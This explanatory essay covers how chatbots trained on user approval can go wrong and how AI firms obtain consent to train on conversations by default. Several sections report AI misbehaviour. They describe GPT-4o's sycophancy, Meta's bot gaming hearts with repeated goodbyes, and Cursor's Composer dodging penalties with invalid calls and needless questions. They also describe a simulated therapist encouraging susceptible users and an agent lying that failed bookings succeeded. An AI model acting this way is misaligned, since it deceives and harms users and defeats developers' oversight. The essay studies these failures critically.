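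OpenAI said in a 2025 post that it pays attention to whether people return each day, week or month, because a return shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is a revealed-preference argument, which infers what people want from what they do. Counting returns is better than counting minutes, since it gives no direct credit for prolonging a conversation when the user tries to leave. But it would still count a visit made out of habit or attachment as a sign of usefulness.

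Returning users also matter to OpenAI's business. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times report that the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff in October 2025 of severe competitive pressure and linked to a list of goals, one of which was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that the company missed a target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

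A business target is different from a training reward, and a company can attract more users by making a better product. But a team under pressure to raise daily use has a reason to pick whichever version of a chatbot people find harder to leave.

OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms give the reflective self a chance to decide. The example in the 2025 post has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so the only button for stopping also praises the conversation. OpenAI doesn't say that it learns from these clicks, but if it did, it would count some users' wish to leave as approval.

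### Asking people instead

Companies could rely less on usage by asking people what they think, preferably some time later. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a company that compared chatbots after one conversation would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the warmer versions nearly threefold. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for well-being, recommends measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. If a company asked the tenant six weeks later whether they had recovered the deposit, it might discover a mistake that it couldn't see from Tuesday's visit.

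Such surveys need many replies. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with the current version of a chatbot, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 62%. By the usual statistical standard, it needs about 9,300 replies for each version. If one person in 20 responds, it has to send the survey to about 186,000 people per version. A very large service could do this but would have to wait six weeks for the result. Delayed surveys are therefore better suited to deciding whether to keep a new version than to labelling individual answers.

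Low response rates also bring back the problem of silence, especially if the most dissatisfied users have left before the survey arrives.

People may also say they want things that make them look good. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, more than twice as many as asked for anything else. They may well have meant it, but truthfulness is also a respectable thing to ask for, and the same people might enjoy flattering answers. No respondents asked for inner harmony or a sense of belonging, probably more because these don't come to mind when people think about software than because they don't matter to them.

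Ranking by considered preferences can have unwelcome effects too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what each person said they wanted, the timelines became less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Surveys also can't fully separate the preferences people already had from those a product created. Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month increased people's stated interest in AI companionship, so a company that surveyed them afterwards would find demand that the chatbot had helped create.

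Surveys may be most useful for showing which behaviour to trust. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of extra data can help a company distinguish between kinds of content. For example, a survey of a few thousand people might show that those who return to finish a piece of work are usually glad they did, while those who chat past midnight often regret it. The company could then count the first kind of visit as a success and ignore the second.

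Developers could also pay more attention to choices that people make in advance. The participants who set limits on their phones revealed a preference through their behaviour, just as they did when they opened Instagram, but they set the limits before they were tempted. A companion app could let people set a finishing time or ask for plain goodbyes. If someone asks on Sunday for conversations to end at eleven, that request is better evidence of what they want than the messages they send at midnight.

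## What models learn when approval is the reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever has earned a high reward. If thumbs-ups are the reward, good advice will often earn more of them than bad advice, and the model will improve. But a chatbot could also earn them in other ways. It could please the tenant by declaring that the landlord is obviously in the wrong. It could persuade the tenant that nobody gets a whole deposit back, so that they are happy with half. Or it could avoid complaints by replying that the law varies and a lawyer would know. Training uses only the reward, so it can't distinguish any of these answers from good advice.

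Even a small difference in approval can change a model a lot. Suppose 60% of tenants would approve of a correct answer and 65% would approve of a flattering wrong one. The model now gives the flattering answer 10% of the time and the correct one otherwise. The standard objective is approval minus β times the model's drift from its starting point. Training that fully optimizes this objective multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.05/β). The flattering answer's share rises from 10% to 23% if β is 0.05, to 58% if β is 0.02, and to 94% if β is 0.01.

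### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users even when doing so makes it less accurate or harms their interests. In a well-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

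OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to this weakening because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

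OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release. So did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company went ahead because users had liked the update. In a blog post, Simon Willison considers trusting these results over its expert testers to be OpenAI's biggest mistake.

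The A/B test was badly suited to finding this problem. It measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had become better at pleasing people would tend to do well on all three.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that bad behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish each update's known limitations.

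### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues tested what happens as user approval counts for more. They used one reward model that predicted hearts, one for helpfulness that was trained on annotators' judgements, and one for safety. They trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

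| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The aggressive version wrote more cheerful replies with more exclamation marks for everyone who used it, including the great majority who never left a heart. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

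The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the developers wanted. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

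Han and colleagues sensibly chose hearts because they were associated with new users staying active. A ten-percentage-point higher share of messages with hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But this correlation came from ordinary use, before the chatbot was trained to collect hearts. After that training, an early goodbye might collect a heart without making the user more likely to return. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

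### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

In several experiments, people have preferred sycophantic answers, though usually by modest margins. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who had a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the researchers reported that participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses about 9% higher in quality.

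In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, people rated the sycophantic and neutral versions about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

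Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial. People assigned the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those assigned the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though both groups spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, but ratings given at the end of a pleasant chat would not show it.

More sycophancy doesn't always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss a topic, such as a four-day week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth, the baseline, no special instructions. People rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared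 with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline.

In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary model with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%. Training on ratings like these would probably make an accuracy-first model more like the ordinary one, but would do little to make it extremely sycophantic. The instructions also affected tone, so people might have been happy with a version that disagreed just as firmly but more warmly.

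People seem to dislike flattery when they recognise it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports two studies in which people who found a chatbot more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34). Those who found it more excited trusted it more (correlations of about 0.25), and uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. Training on approval might therefore produce enthusiastic agreement instead of obvious flattery, and users would find the agreement harder to notice.

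Newer models do better on at least one test. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table of benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4.0 for two versions of its successor, GPT-5. However, Naveed and Fain found that the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views on questions about language research 72% of the time, when 50% would be neutral. When a user said they really liked a poem, argument or piece of mathematics, the model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Larger models may give in less often. But GPT-5.4-mini's general knowledge was about the same under all four sets of instructions, so it could evidently have defended many of the answers it abandoned.

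### Influencing the person who gives the rating

A chatbot can also raise its ratings by changing what users believe or do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the users.

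In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then had only 2% of the users reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave the others sensible advice.

A chatbot rewarded for approval can gain by targeting a few users. Suppose sensible advice pleases 98 users out of 100 and encouragement pleases only the other two. If the chatbot treats everyone alike, it gets the most approval by giving sensible advice. But if it can recognise the two from what they write, it can encourage only them and please all 100. Its average approval goes up slightly, and the 98 have no reason to suspect anything because they still get sensible advice.

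In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book tickets but couldn't see whether the booking had gone through. The booking tool always failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had worked. Kongsilp's simulated airline customers also couldn't see the result, which led them to thank an agent for work it hadn't done, but here training on the ratings taught the chatbot to lie.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent such behaviour by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from learning to lie, but the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of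 the training data. The added examples did improve its scores on standard safety tests, which could make a developer think the problem had gone away.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harm. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same on them as the original. Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because when the researchers asked it to reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for the user.

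The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward bad behaviour and the chatbot can recognise them. It can't show how common such users are, because the researchers designed them to reward that behaviour. Williams and colleagues also cite work from the same period in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. The following spring, the GPT-4o update caused a milder problem, sycophancy, in a real product. OpenAI didn't report any targeting of vulnerable users, but it found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more clues about what a particular user will reward.

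### Giving users nothing to reject

Cursor's experience with Composer, its coding model, shows how training can reward a model for avoiding complaints. Jackson and colleagues ran A/B tests with programmers doing their own work and found modest improvements in a version trained on live use. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and it responded about 10% faster.

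The same training produced two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a possible penalty by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid any penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead. Composer began asking questions when an edit was risky. A good programmer also asks when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking more and more often, and the share of responses containing edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

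Staying quiet can also be what users want. Under the reward described earlier, Cursor's code-suggesting Tab model earns nothing for staying quiet but gains by making suggestions that users are likely enough to accept. Jackson and colleagues report that after training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If Tab had as many opportunities to make suggestions as before, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total and rejected fewer. Composer's reward lacked a similar balance between acting and holding back.

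Suppose a company penalises answers that draw complaints and discards those that get no response. If its chatbot tells a tenant that a landlord can't charge for faded paint, and this turns out to be wrong, the tenant may complain. If it says only that the rules depend on the circumstances, the tenant will probably leave without responding. Discarding silence avoids guessing what the tenant thought, but it also makes a useless answer less likely to be penalised than a clear one.

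Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. That is plausible for code, which programmers can run, but less convincing for advice that users can't check. Even Cursor found that its model was asking too many questions by tracking how often it made edits.

### When the system changes what users want

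The problems so far arise mostly because ratings don't reflect what users would think if they knew more. A harder problem arises when a system changes what users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage better habits. Alice would then eat badly and feel satisfied. Her approval would be sincere, but the outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

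Another of their examples puts numbers on the problem. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will become a believer and want more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him as he is now, and each later one is worth +100 to the Bob who believes. What the system should do depends on which Bob's preferences count:

- If each step counts according to what Bob wants at the time, the total is +100 after three exposures, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn him into a believer.
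- If only his final preferences count, even a single exposure looks like a success, because the Bob it has created is the judge.
- If only his initial preferences count, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob starts out as a believer, it will try to keep him one even after he has changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human ratings is closest to using final preferences, the ones people have after the AI has influenced them, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. More accurate ratings wouldn't help, because they would only capture more accurately what the changed person wants.

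Making the system plan less far ahead can remove its incentive to win someone over across several steps, but it can also encourage influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and a system optimized only for the next click doesn't account for that loss.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious. One of their own proposals allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This rule protects Bob, but it would also forbid a teacher from persisting with a pupil who hates poetry at first and is later grateful. The ratings in the two cases could be identical, so someone has to judge whether the influence itself was acceptable.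 Companion chatbots may already require this judgement, since the relationship-seeking ones in the four-week trial described earlier increased people's interest in AI companionship.

### Balancing several rewards

One remedy is to combine user approval with other rewards. Meta's moderate version gave approval less weight than the aggressive one did. It gained about a third as many extra hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by about 5% instead of 16%. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from it, but the share of its replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled.

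Part of the difficulty may be that each of Meta's reward models scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model never scored the replies that training was adjusting to get more hearts. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. A goodbye could then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but probably not when they had just said hello.

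The other rewards also have to catch what users miss. If annotators know no more about tenancy law than the tenant does, a helpfulness model trained on their judgements may reward confident mistakes that the tenant would also miss. The balance between rewards can also fail when a company changes something else. OpenAI found that several changes, each promising on its own, had together weakened the signal that kept GPT-4o from flattering people.

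### Judging after the outcome is known

Another remedy is to ask people to rate the response later, when they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer, who might need a television with 8K resolution, had to rely on what it said. When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose but the real benefit to them fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

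Their alternative is to simulate what happens after the purchase and show the evaluator the result before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by exaggerating.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. They scored real benefit as −1 if a person bought something unsuitable and 0 if the person bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

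| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

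The test favoured this method. A language model supplied the ratings used in training, participants chose from a few set questions, and the answers were yes-or-no facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. A simulation judging the deposit advice would have to predict how the landlord would respond and perhaps how a court would rule. A company could instead wait for the real result, but it would have to keep the conversation linked to the tenant for weeks and collect more details about the dispute. The tenant's permission to train on Monday's conversation wouldn't automatically cover that.

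Later ratings help when a user was mistaken about the facts, but they don't help with Alice, who knows what she is eating and no longer minds.

### Checks before release

Companies can also test each new version before releasing it to users, but a test based on approval may repeat the training's mistakes. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from the heart reward model correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of real hearts. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to screen new versions, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They are right to insist on the other checks, because the heart score alone would have put the version with the most goodbyes first.

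Measuring behaviour directly is often more useful. A company can count how often a chatbot says goodbye, asks a question instead of doing the work, or changes a correct answer when a user objects. These counts need interpretation, since some questions are necessary and some objections are valid, but a sudden change in one helps developers decide what to investigate.

Harm to a small group is much harder to find. If one conversation in 100 involved the kind of temptation that Williams and colleagues simulated, and 2% of those conversations were with susceptible users, harmful encouragement would appear in one conversation in 5,000. Reviewers who read 1,000 conversations at random would have an 82% chance of finding no examples, and would have to read about 15,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers to the kinds of prompts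 used in training, which is more efficient but requires access that outside testers usually lack.

Frequent updates leave less time for testing. Cursor's automated tests can catch a drop in Composer's coding ability, but its five-hour release cycle doesn't give experts days to get used to a model's manner. Expert testers were the ones who sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. A company that updates a chatbot this quickly could still have people test selected versions at length, as long as it keeps earlier versions ready to restore.

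## How chatbot makers obtain permission by default

To train on users' reactions, a company needs their conversations. Most chatbot makers get them through a setting that stays on until the user turns it off. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which summarises AI vendors' own pages, lists 15 of 27 tools as training on users' data by default as of 2 December 2026. Nine did not, and for the other three it depended on a setting. Whether these defaults are lawful is separate from whether users have given permission.

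### One conversation under Google's terms

Suppose the tenant had asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, Monday's question about the deposit. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see or Google to use. A tenant who never opened the notice would not know about this request.

Google's Keep Activity setting controls whether the company may train on a user's Gemini chats, and Google turns it on by default for users aged 18 or over. The same setting controls whether users can look up their old chats. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found no option to keep the history and refuse the training. Turning the setting off takes only a few clicks, but it also disconnects Gemini from some other apps, including Google Workspace,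 so users who refuse training lose features unrelated to it.

Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. In the meantime, human reviewers read some of them. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, though a landlord's name typed into the chat would probably still be there. The reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for Google to learn from. Google treats the tenant's silence as permission to use the chat, but not as approval of the answer, because the reviewer assesses that directly.

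If the tenant turns Keep Activity off on Wednesday, Google stops training on their future chats and keeps those chats for 72 hours. It can still have people review chats for safety and turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services. The tenant can delete Monday's chat from the history, but if a reviewer has already read it, Google keeps a copy for up to three years. Deleting the chat doesn't remove that copy because the copy is no longer linked to the account.

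### Current terms of five services

The table compares Gemini with four other services as of early December 2026. It draws mainly on the companies' own pages, including Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a notice from Meta about its training data, and the terms of service of GitHub, which makes the Copilot coding assistant.

| Service and date of terms | Default for individuals | Business accounts | Minors | Retention | Exceptions |
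|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (undated) | Trains unless the user opts out | No training unless the organisation opts in | A parent can control training on a linked teen account | No period on the training page | Temporary chats excluded; rated conversations included |
| Claude (undated; 2025 announcement) | Trains if the setting is on, as it was in the 2025 pop-up | No training unless the customer gives feedback or otherwise agrees | Users must be 18 | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Incognito chats excluded; rated and safety-flagged conversations included |
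| Gemini (October 2026) | Trains while Keep Activity is on | No training without the customer's permission, on qualifying plans | Keep Activity is on by default only from 18 | 18 months, adjustable; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years after review | Temporary chats excluded; feedback brings in recent chats |
| Meta AI (undated) | Trains | Not covered in the notice | Not covered in the notice | No period in the notice | Right to object in the EU and UK |
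| GitHub Copilot (April 2026) | Trains unless the user opts out | No training | Minimum age 13, with no separate training rule | No period in the AI section | Stored private code excluded, unless the user gives it to Copilot |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all treat silence from a business as a refusal, though the first three let businesses opt in to training. Silence from an individual mostly counts as consent. An individual's conversation can be just as private as a company's, so the difference probably has more to do with bargaining power than privacy. Businesses have lawyers who read the terms, and can take a large contract elsewhere.

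Meta gives most people the least control. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that users could not opt out if they talked to Meta's AI or posted publicly. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) had noted exceptions for Brazil and Europe, and said that Meta would not use deleted chats for future training. After Meta announced new terms in October 2026, Cole's *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026) reported that people in the UK and EU could still object to certain uses "for now". Meta (2025) also said that from 16 December that year it would use conversations with its AI to personalise posts and advertisements in most regions.

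The gaps in the table are fairly typical. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, some kept the data indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. The policies also often left out essential information. Some practices have since changed, and AI Policy Log now lists Microsoft's Copilot among the tools that don't train by default. Because the study covered what companies disclose, it couldn't establish exactly which conversations were used for training.

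### When a rating also hands over the conversation

Turning training off does not always keep a conversation out of training. OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if an opted-out user rates an answer in it. When a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic also stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It removes the link to the user's ID first and doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations.

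Google can collect more than the conversation a user rates. If someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, along with uploaded files and data from connected apps in those chats. If the tenant describes the dispute at eight on Monday evening and complains about the soup recipe at noon on Tuesday, Google could also receive the story about the landlord and a copy of the tenancy agreement. Trained staff may read this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years instead of 72 hours.

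The companies have a reasonable argument for collecting some context. An engineer can't do much with a thumbs-down without seeing the answer, and a person who reports a problem usually wants someone to look at it. But agreeing to an investigation is different from agreeing to training, and neither agreement obviously covers the person's earlier chats.

Whether clicking a rating button counts as permission depends on what the user sees before submitting the rating. Anthropic opens a feedback form, and users give permission if they read there that the whole conversation will go to the company for training and then submit the form. If the explanation appears only on a help page, most users have given only their opinion of the answer. A company could avoid the ambiguity by recording only the rating and offering a second button to share the conversation.

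GitHub lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the data it may train on, but says that it excludes interaction data from people who have opted out, so it seems not to make an exception for ratings. At work, a rating can override the employer's default, because Anthropic may train on conversations in its commercial products when a customer sends feedback. An employee who gives a bad summary a thumbs-down could therefore release a document that the employer expected to keep out of training.

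The exception also affects what the company learns about approval, because the only conversations it receives from people who have opted out are those that pleased or annoyed them enough to click.

### How Anthropic and GitHub changed their terms

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that, until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer conversations only if users turned the setting on. Anthropic announced the switch to opt-out consent on 28 August in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The company said the data would help it build models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and make its systems for detecting harmful content less likely to flag harmless conversations. It also extended data retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training.

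Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window. TechYes, a technology news site, described a large black "Accept" button for the updated terms and, in smaller print, a training switch already set to "on". Anthropic first set a deadline of 28 September, then moved it to 8 October. After that, users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude, but they could refuse training.

This comes fairly close to meeting Simmons's conditions for consent by silence. Users had a deadline and an easy way to object, and they could refuse without losing the service. It is less clear that they knew what they were being asked. Someone who pressed Accept to get back to work agreed to the new terms but may not have noticed that the window also contained a question about training. Anthropic could have shown two equally large buttons with neither selected.

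The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. But training data can include the entire conversation, so a person who reopened an old chat to ask one more question could make all of it available for training. If the tenant went back to Monday's chat to check the name of a form, that would affect both what the company could infer about approval and what it was allowed to use.

GitHub made a similar change in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), which was posted on 25 March and gave individual Copilot users until 24 April to opt out of having their data used for AI training. The data includes prompts, suggestions, accepted or edited code, file names and the code around the cursor. Under its terms, GitHub gives 30 days' notice of important changes, on its website or by email, and treats continued use after that as agreement. Continued use could be said to show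 consent only if the programmer had read the notice. Users who wanted to refuse had to open their Copilot settings and change a menu from its default to "Disabled".

GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, gave two reasons for the new default. He said that training on data from Microsoft employees had raised the rate at which programmers accepted suggestions in several languages, and that the default matched "established industry practices". The first is evidence that training on real use helps, though acceptance measures approval rather than whether the code is right. The second is much weaker, because a practice can become established without anyone agreeing to it.

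GitHub respected some earlier refusals. An older setting, described in Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Copilot policies, features, and extensions for individuals*, let people stop GitHub from using their code snippets for product improvements. Anyone who had turned it off stayed opted out of training. People who had left it on were moved into the new programme unless they objected, although GitHub had said at the time that it did not train models on their data by default. GitHub used their silence about product improvements to set their default for training.

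### How much a default decides

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent to organ donation across European countries in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). In four countries where people had to sign up, between 4% and 28% were registered as donors. In seven where the law presumed consent unless people objected, the figure was 86% or higher. Countries differ in other ways, so the researchers also asked 161 Americans to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be a donor. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate.

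A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% of them agreed, so the opt-out default came much closer than the opt-in default to what people actively chose. This is the best argument for treating silence as agreement, but it holds only if most people would agree to the particular use. A chatbot company could check by showing a random sample of new users two buttons, with neither preselected. Even if 79% chose to allow training, an opt-out default would be wrong for about a fifth of users.

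Defaults do not always have such a large effect. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 40% and 70% of people agreeing in a yes-or-no choice. Some studies found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Defaults tended to work better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and when people took them as a recommendation or felt that they already had the default option. A training switch that is already on may well look like a recommendation from the company.

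*Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse, 2002) found an even larger difference in an early privacy experiment. The researchers asked people who had completed an online health survey for permission to contact them about other surveys. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, 48% agreed. When they had to tick a box to avoid being contacted, 96% counted as agreeing. About half of the agreement in the second group therefore depended on how the researchers set up the question. The wording changed along with the default, from "Notify me" to "Do NOT notify me", and both changes probably contributed.

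In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues tested cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that if every box started unticked, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies. Agreement to chatbot training would probably be higher, because visitors get almost nothing in return for accepting cookies, but a chatbot company still has good reason to fear that few users would agree.

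### Would enough people opt in?

A low opt-in rate still leaves a large service with plenty of data. If a chatbot had 500 million users and 1% agreed to training, the company could learn from 5 million people, about 24 times the number of IP addresses in the first public version of WildChat. At the same rate, a start-up with 50,000 users would have only 500 volunteers, so it would have a much stronger argument that it needs a different default or money to pay people.

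Volunteers may also be unrepresentative, which is harder to solve. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users ask about legal problems, and 2% of them opt in, compared with 5% of everyone else. Legal questions would then make up only about 4% of the training data. The company could give each legal question more weight, as search engines do with rarely seen results. But weighting wouldn't help if, for example, the tenants who opted in had simpler disputes than those who didn't.

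Data from users who opt in can be skewed. WildChat, which offered free access in exchange for data, received an unusually high share of sexual requests. But anonymous access to an expensive model attracts different people than an opt-in setting in an ordinary account does. Opt-out data are also skewed, because they leave out businesses and the people who care most about privacy.

ShareLM relies on volunteers who get no such access in return. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that collects volunteers' conversations with various chatbots for public research. Volunteers can rate the answers and delete any conversation before it leaves their computer. The collection contains more than two million conversations, but most come from existing datasets such as WildChat. ShareLM shows that people can give permission one conversation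 at a time, but it doesn't show that many would. The maker of a well-known chatbot could ask far more people than a research team can, and could offer a discount to those who agree.

One argument for training on conversations by default is safety. People who use a chatbot to plan a fraud are unlikely to volunteer their conversations, so a company that trained its misuse detectors only on volunteered conversations would miss the cases it most needs. But Anthropic already allows itself to train its safety systems on flagged conversations, whatever the user's setting. That exception covers much of what a company needs to catch misuse, which weakens the safety argument for training on everyone else's conversations. Harmless conversations do help reduce false alarms, but volunteers could supply many of those.

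GitHub's evidence shows that data from real work help improve models, but those data came from employees of its parent company. The evidence doesn't show that the data must come from customers who never objected. GitHub's earlier success with edits from internal volunteers also suggests that such customers' data aren't necessary.

### People who never used the chatbot

The landlord in Monday's conversation has no setting to change. The tenant may have given the landlord's name and address and a one-sided account of their quarrel, and the landlord will probably never find out. None of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent applies to someone who doesn't know there is anything to consent to.

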